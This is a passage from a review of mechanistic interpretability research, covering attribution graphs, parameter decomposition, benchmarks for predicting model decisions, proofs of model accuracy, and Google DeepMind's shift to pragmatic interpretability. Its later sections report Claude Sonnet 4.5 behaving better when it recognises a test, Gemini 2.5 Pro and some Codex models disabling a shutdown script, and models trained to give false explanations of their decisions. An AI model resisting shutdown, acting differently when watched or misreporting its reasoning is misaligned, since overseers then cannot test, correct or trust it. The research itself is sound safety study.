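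The addition graph also contains features for specific pairs of digits, such as a 6 and a 9. The algebra explains why some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. Suppose a feature computes its input by adding one amount for each number. Call this input $f(x,y)$. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left exceed its threshold, so at least one term on the right must too. The feature is then also active for 1+3 or 2+4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Shlegeris's example with four strings uses the same argument.

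A broader test ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the changes in later features. The sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. Since the test used absolute values, it didn't check whether the changes went in the predicted direction.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected model and the original. One layer later, the resulting shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the match became much worse over further layers. The sizes of the shifts diverged even more than their directions, and the researchers suspect the frozen divisors are the cause. Freezing the divisors may therefore be a mild simplification only for small changes.

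The experiments on individual graphs are weaker evidence than they look. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, changing A is almost certain to change B as predicted, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights, so only effects further downstream test the graph. The researchers also froze the original model's attention patterns during these experiments and usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Some changes had to be several times the feature's normal activation before the output changed.

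A cross-layer transcoder can also omit steps in the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features, which shortened the graph. If the original model does reinforce these features layer by layer, the shorter graph misrepresents how it computes the answer.

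The weights between features could in principle explain the model's behaviour on all prompts. But many large weights connect features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues attribute such weights to interference, a side effect of millions of features sharing one residual stream. Filtering weights by how often their features are active together removes many of these, but it can also remove real connections in which one feature keeps another inactive.

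Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models. Training a transcoder still takes considerable compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

### Explaining where the heads attend

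Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that "Sally" is the right name to copy because it followed the earlier "Aunt". For induction, the graph reveals less than the 2021 weight analysis of two-layer models did.

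Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with their sums over pairs of features. A pair with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ and directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ contributes $a_1 a_2\,d_1 W_{QK} d_2^{\top}$ to the attention score before scaling, and the remaining terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. Using this in a graph also requires knowing which heads carry each edge. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge crosses only one layer and its attention part is a sum over single heads. However, edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and that linearity was the main advantage of transcoders.

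In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy the name respond partly to names in general and partly to a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect.

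In another case, Kamath and colleagues studied how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish right from wrong sums, such as 18+5=23 and 18+6=23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

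*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. The attention score is high when features in the query and the key align within one of these parts.

### Decomposing the weights themselves

A transcoder has its own weights, so it can reproduce an MLP layer's outputs by a different method. Parameter decomposition avoids this risk by splitting the model's original matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as

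$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent that reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the equation exact. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Infinitely many such splits exist, so any claim that one of them reflects the model's mechanisms depends on the training objective that selects it.

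The objective is for only a few subcomponents to matter on any one token. An auxiliary network gives each subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every position. The researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number between $g$ and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may have any strength from zero to full. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of these numbers.

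The training loss has five terms. Two penalise changes in the output, one for random combinations and one for combinations that an adversarial search selects to do the most damage. Two more limit how many subcomponents are important at each position and how often each one is important. The last keeps $\Delta$ small.

Testing many combinations rules out a trivial solution in which every training text has its own invented set of weights, which produces the right output for that text and is the only set marked as important. With all the other sets switched off, the reconstruction would be perfect but would reveal nothing about the model. Switching on some of the other sets would ruin the output, so the solution would fail the test. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the method, used only random combinations, which are less likely to expose such problems.

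Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 subcomponents in use, an average of 205 were important at each position. The model's loss rose as follows when they left out $\Delta$ and varied the rest:

| What remains | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Important ones intact, the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
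| Important ones only, depending on the cut-off | 2.94–3.02 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The loss is lower when the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are partly present than when they are absent, so they still contribute something.

The adversarial test gave worse results. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition must survive every such search, because an adversary can exploit tiny interference from parts that normally play no role. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

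With the same number of active units, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same model's MLP layers. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the transcoders adapted more narrowly to whichever objective was used. The methods differed more clearly in their tendency to produce overly specific features. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

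The method also applies to attention layers, where most subcomponents span several heads. Since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both sums of subcomponents, an attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. In the second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while ablating other query subcomponents had little effect. A "previous-token head" may therefore be only the most visible part of a mechanism that several heads share.

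Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the subcomponents behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They selected one set of subcomponents by requiring only that it produce "her" with everything else removed, and another by also requiring it to withstand random and adversarial combinations of the rest. These are the probabilities of "her":

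| Set | Everything else removed | Random strengths | Adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two simple paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other predicts a pronoun after the verb "lost". But together they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, just as Gao and Gao's 189 heads produced a larger margin than the full model. They don't include whatever suppresses competing predictions in the full model. The larger set captures more of this, but the researchers did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents.

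Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether the decomposition helps with editing a model. They took one subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its output direction to promote the letter "o". The model then predicted surprised faces. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the same weight matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens, but not across ordinary text. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable example.

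The original obstacle remains under parameter decomposition, because the effects of the subcomponents of an MLP layer's input matrix still combine nonlinearly at the layer's neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues summarise each interaction in their graphs with a gradient, which can fail in the same ways as attribution patching. Such a graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output.

Scale is the other open problem. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen3-8B, a model more than 100 times as large. The method decomposes activations and weights together and ties each part of a matrix to the activation features it reads or writes. Each matrix also has its own reconstruction target, so training doesn't rely only on the model's final output. The method recovered mechanisms behind the Mary-and-John circuit. Tying the weights to features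 leaves fewer possible splits, but it probably also makes the result depend on the quality of those features.

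## Do the explanations predict new prompts and other models?

An explanation can fit all the prompts used to build it and still be wrong about others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would refute it. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and under small changes to the inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to state in advance what should happen under new conditions, and then check.

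The paper describes a neuron that is active when a translation model chooses the masculine form for "doctor". If all the doctors in the data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might be responding to men or to doctors. Repeating the measurement on similar sentences can't separate these explanations, but they make different predictions about a man who isn't a doctor. Only a response to doctors would mean that the model infers gender from profession.

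The paper rates four families of methods against its three standards and finds that none clearly meets them all. Attention patterns fail all three, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that ablation or patching can show that a component matters without showing what it does. They recommend using the component's proposed role to make predictions, including which later quantities should change and which should not. Gao and Gao's attention formula was specific enough to be tested this way, and it failed.

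### Predicting a model's decisions

Benchmarks such as MIB compare interpretability methods with one another. A tool for predicting behaviour also has to do better than methods that don't look inside the model. If a model will describe its own rule when asked, a tool that recovers the rule adds nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark designed to control for it.

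They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input has ten named fields, and each model learned its own hidden rule, a decision tree that tests between one and four of them. The models fall into three groups:

- Some learned to give only the decision.
- Some learned to add a true explanation, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
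- Some learned to add a false explanation that mentions only fields the rule doesn't use.

Because the researchers chose the rules and the explanations, they know how much a model's own words reveal. They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions seen so far, $V$ the model's verbal explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

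$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already give. If a true explanation already determines the decision, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

In the test itself, GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output on the same ten inputs, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs. These are the percentages of the model's decisions that it predicted correctly:

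| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
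| Vote among decision trees (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models' explanations of themselves were truthful, asking for them worked best. Otherwise, gradients did about 3 to 5 percentage points better than the ten decisions alone, as did relevance patching, a related method that changes how gradients pass through the network's nonlinear parts. The other tools gave no reliable benefit.

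The last row gives the result for a program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote, without access to the model's internals. On models with false explanations, it was only 0.2 points behind relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree. But its success means that the ten decisions contained information that GPT-5.1 had missed, so the tools may have helped partly by making that information easier to find.

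Relevance patching helped more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting decisions. For models without explanations, it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields (which penalises both missed and wrongly included fields) from 61.6% to 78.4%. To predict decisions, GPT-5.1 also had to work out the thresholds, and a tree that tests four fields has 15 branching points. On such trees, accuracy was 60.8% with relevance patching, 57.2% without any tool, and 59.0% when copying the decision on the most similar known input.

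To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each tool gave five fields in the car-buying task. For relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variance in the scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained only 2%, while the field's name alone explained 47%. The logit lens scores therefore mostly reflected what was in the prompt rather than what the model used to decide.

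The sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing used features learned from the published Gemma models, not the fine-tuned copies, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The hidden rules are also much simpler than most behaviour people want to explain. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the poor results more worrying, because real audits would be harder. They also had an AI agent run 78 experiments to find a better method, but the agent improved accuracy over relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

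In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result on a different problem, predicting whether a model's answer is correct. They used five tasks whose mechanisms had been at least partly identified in earlier work. In one, the task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the mechanism includes intermediate results such as whether the price exceeds the lower bound.

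To judge an answer to a new prompt, researchers copy the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result from that prompt into prompts the model answered correctly. If the model then gives the same answer as it did on the new prompt, it probably used its usual mechanism on the new prompt, and the answer is probably right. The new prompts differ from the original ones in ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars or using names from another language.

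Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the new kinds of prompt, the method beat earlier ones by 13.84% on average. On familiar prompts, it was about as good as, or slightly better than, using the model's own confidence.

This result is consistent with Pando's because Huang and colleagues started from mechanisms that other researchers had already found and checked, while Pando tested whether tools could reveal an unknown rule from ten inputs. Huang and colleagues' method also needs the model's activations and answer on the new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict what the model will answer.

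### Transfer between models

Chlenski and colleagues studied whether one model can stand in for another. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, they recorded the log-odds (the logit difference between "yes" and "no") and the attributions, which are the changes in log-odds when they deleted one sentence of the prompt.

For each pair among the eleven models, they computed $r^2$, the square of the correlation between the two models' values. This is the share of the variance in one model's values that a straight-line function of the other's can explain. It varied widely between pairs, with a median of 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. For attributions, it ranged from 0.031 to 0.826, and was highest between two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

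$r^2$ measures how well a straight line fits, whatever its slope, so it ignores differences in scale. If one model's log-odds were always twice the other's, $r^2$ would be 1 even though the models differed in confidence. A low value rules out the simplest kind of transfer, in which a linear map converts one model's final vectors and answer direction into the other's. The models could still be similar in more complicated ways.

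Differences in which parts of the text models rely on explain only part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 2 on the half of questions whose answer is "yes" and −2 on the other half, and that each adds independent noise with variance 1. Within either group, the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated. Over all questions, the covariance is 4 and each variance is 5, so the correlation is 0.8 and $r^2$ is 0.64. This correlation arises only because both models usually favour the correct answer. It doesn't carry over to attributions, because subtracting the log-odds before and after a deletion removes the offset between the two groups.

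Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated the medians for separate groups of questions:

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "yes", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "no", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Separating the questions by correct answer nearly removes the gap. The gap reverses in the last two rows, but selecting only questions that both models get right also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation between predictions. Agreement on attributions seems moderate whichever questions one uses. Shuffled attributions gave an $r^2$ of 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so the median of 0.451 is above chance but not close to the best possible value. When the researchers deleted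 single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168.

Attention patterns were much more similar across models. Among the five open models whose internals the researchers could examine, the median $r^2$ for average attention to each part of the prompt was 0.904. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (median $r^2$ of 0.002). This is less surprising given that attention patterns reflect only a head's QK circuit, not its OV circuit.

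The comparison is also somewhat biased against attention, because attention weights are never negative, while an attribution can be positive or negative depending on whether a sentence favours "yes" or "no". Attention could therefore identify all the important sentences and still have an $r^2$ near zero. The distance a deletion moves the final vector, which is also never negative, explained 10.8% of the variance in the absolute size of another model's attributions, and 42.5% when the comparison included only sentences from the passage. The near-zero $r^2$ is therefore good evidence that attention doesn't predict the direction of an effect, but weaker evidence that it doesn't predict the size.

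Deleting a sentence also moved the final vector a similar distance across models (median $r^2$ of 0.843), but the angle between this movement and the direction from "no" to "yes" differed (median $r^2$ of 0.201). The models seem to respond about equally strongly to a deletion, but it affects their answers differently.

A stand-in model can still be useful for some prompts. In the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. A simple count of shared words identified it 63% of the time, and chance would give 29%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%.

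These results don't show whether circuits transfer between models, because the researchers deleted input text rather than internal components. Two models could depend on the same sentence but process it with different heads, or have similar heads but weigh the evidence differently. The study also covers only tasks with a small, fixed set of possible answers. It excludes the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide the probabilities the method requires.

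Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that implement it change. If so, a claim such as "the model copies the name that isn't repeated" would transfer to new models better than a list of attention heads. To test this, researchers would have to find the corresponding components in each model and intervene on them, as Gao and Gao did in three models.

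### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs, including those that a test on sampled prompts would miss. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most models. If researchers understand how the model works, they should be able to prove a good bound with much less computation.

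Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Path expansion splits the model into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, while the direct path contributes very little.

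There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The split into paths makes it unnecessary to check them all. Let $s_j$ be the attention score of the number at position $j$, let $v_j$ be how much the OV circuit favours the right answer over some wrong one when the head attends there, and let $d$ be the contribution of the direct path. If we ignore the small effects of position, the right answer wins when

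$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j + d) > 0$$

Suppose the input contains the largest number, the last number and two others, $a$ and $b$. The sum is then the average of the sums for two other inputs, one with $a$ in both places and one with $b$ in both. If the model is right on those two inputs, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three different numbers, which leaves a few hundred thousand cases.

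Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, the attention scores hardly depend on the last number, so a proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst one. These are the average bounds for some of the 102 proof strategies:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Use the split into paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
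| Also group small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the errors | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The split into paths reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, and the bound falls only because the shorter proofs rely on more assumptions.

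A bound is valid even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Where the explanation doesn't determine what a part of the model does, the proof assumes the worst possible value, so a poor explanation leads to a weak bound. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". For proofs of the same length, they found that the bound was usually tighter for models that matched the simplified account of attention more closely.

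This is an unusually strong test by the standards of "Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation". The guarantee covers every input, so a bad explanation can't look good by fitting only selected prompts, and the same strategies worked on 151 separately trained models. "Evaluating Explanations" (2025) recommends the method for scoring explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If two parts of a model can each lower the right answer's lead by 1, but never on the same input, the true worst case is a loss of 1. A proof that treats them separately can only show that the loss is at most 2. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the QK circuit separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

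#### Beyond attention

Gross and colleagues' models had no MLP, the part where path expansion breaks down. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to the MLP of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. They found that the sum over its neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

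Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron corresponds to one thin rectangle under the curve, so standard error bounds for numerical integration give a meaningful bound on the MLP's error without the need to run it on every pair of inputs. This works because the neurons follow a regular pattern, which the neurons of a language model may not do.

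A proof can also help decide between competing explanations. Two earlier papers explained differently how small networks learn to combine elements of a group, such as reorderings of five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not derive a useful lower bound on accuracy from either explanation. They then proposed their own, which draws on both. Proofs based on it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models they trained, and the check ran three times faster than trying every input. The failure of the earlier explanations is weaker evidence than the success of the new one, because someone might find a better way to turn the earlier ones into proofs.

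Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure based on crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but describe the activations of many layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon^{l}$ is the error bound after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon^{l} = K^{l}\varepsilon^{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l$$

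where $K^l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could double an error, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand. The procedure gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter language model, but not for the whole model.

#### Guarantees near a given input

Other researchers prove statements only about inputs close to a given one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) begin by showing why such proofs might be useful for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed most of the 20 leading sparse autoencoder features in the worst-affected layer. Some of these changes may be correct, since GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of such replacements.

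One method computes a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the part of the model it represents, for all activations in a region that includes the effects of substituting synonyms. Retraining the sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 leading features could be guaranteed to survive a change of wording. Current verification software can't follow such a region through an entire language model, so each guarantee covers one layer.

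In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply similar software to circuits in small image-recognition networks. They can prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every small change to an image. They can also prove this for a range of replacement values in the ablated parts, which addresses the problem that a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation. Circuits that they found by testing only sampled inputs diverged from the network after tiny changes.

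#### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what typically happens, instead of proving what must happen, could avoid accumulating errors. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues do this for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method uses only the weights to calculate the approximate mean and spread of the activations at each layer, along with statistics describing how far the distribution departs from a normal one. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as averaging over sampled inputs.

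The advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which sampling easily misses and which matter most if they are dangerous. But the method gives no guarantee, and its analysis relies on the weights being random and independent. Training creates the dependencies between weights that mechanistic explanations are meant to describe.

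## Which basic interpretability work is productive

Most of the tools in the Pando benchmark didn't help predict a model's decisions, and proofs based on mechanisms so far cover only small networks or single layers. Given results like these, some researchers want to concentrate on problems where they can soon tell whether a method helps. Others think this would cut off the research most likely to matter in the long run.

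### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems it expects to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It still considers complete reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

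One reason was disappointment with the field's progress, including the group's own. Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with large errors. Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error isn't just noise. The other reason was that models had begun to behave in ways that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

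The team's main example, which Neel Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The researchers did this without working out a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector from this single pair of prompts.

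The 8% is meaningful only if the vector removed the model's awareness of the test and nothing else. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind's team thinks this is unlikely here, but also reports that many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. To find out why the vectors differ, researchers would need to better understand what they represent, so the example doesn't show that such understanding is unnecessary.

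### Proxy tasks, simple methods and time limits

The team requires each project to have a long-term goal and a proxy task, a test on today's models that would give evidence of progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. A proxy task can also be a single prediction that a particular intervention will have a particular effect.

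Proxy tasks can be misleading. A lie detector that reacts only to statements like "I should lie now" could do well on a benchmark and miss real deception. In one experiment that the team admires, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other groups to find it. The dataset those groups received included the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The team doubts that such a search would find a goal that nobody had planted.

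The second rule is to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector. The team followed this rule when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

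This experiment shows that a clearer instruction is enough to change the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that confusion caused it, because a firm instruction might also override a tendency to resist. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarification.

The third rule limits curiosity-driven exploration to a fixed period, ideally two weeks. Researchers must then look for a proxy task that confirms what they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once or move on. They should also start with models and behaviours that resemble future systems. The team doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 small among these, so a project like the Mary-and-John circuit would need a special justification.

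A new method has to beat simple alternatives. An explanation has to make a nontrivial prediction that comes true, and it should concern something relevant to safety. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, applies these rules more loosely. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. In a project on how a model represents its "Assistant" character, the researchers experimented for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction they could test. Google DeepMind's team thinks this approach works for Lindsey's group because its members have early access to new models and unusually good judgement.

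### Probes against sparse autoencoders

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders strongly influenced these rules. The team worked on the autoencoders for much of 2024 and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how useful a given reduction was. Team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore compared the autoencoders with linear probes on the practical task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful.

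The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B to compare an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 with classifiers that used one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and the few interpretable features to work better on new kinds of prompt. They tested this on datasets and jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) that did not appear in training.

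The linear probe instead generalised better. On the new prompts, it gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one in more than 99.9% of pairs. The best single autoencoder feature didn't reliably separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together were enough for familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between single features and the linear probe.

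Part of the reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the stream loses information that matters mostly when the prompts change. When Smith and colleagues trained probes on the reconstruction instead of the stream itself, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. An average reconstruction error wouldn't reveal this difference.

The autoencoder also helped improve the linear probe it was compared with. From its features, the researchers learned that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed such differences before training any probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new prompts.

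Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have performed better, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The result therefore doesn't show whether the autoencoder missed the right features or the researchers were wrong to expect an advantage.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more datasets under conditions that make it hard to train a probe, such as noisy labels. Autoencoder features sometimes did best on a single dataset, as expected by chance across many comparisons. The researchers therefore tested whether adding these features to a set of ordinary methods improved the set as a whole, and found no consistent gain. They also found that simpler methods could detect flaws in datasets about as well as autoencoders could. *Takeaways From Our Recent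 Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Smith and colleagues cite an exception, a study on the misuse of biology in which autoencoder features had a slight advantage. Their colleagues cite another on detecting personal information, although the autoencoder lost there on English text. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, while probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want. Pando's results fit this conclusion less well, because its rules were unknown and autoencoder features still gave no reliable benefit.

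These comparisons measure how well methods detect a concept. A linear probe shows that information is present but doesn't explain how heads and MLP layers produce an answer, so the success of probes doesn't make decompositions of that computation redundant. It does remove one argument for decompositions, that their interpretable parts would soon make better detectors.

### Practical use so far

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concluded in January 2025 that the field had produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer in practice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, surveyed the field again. They describe more applications, but most have serious limits:

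| Use | What the survey reports |
|---|---|
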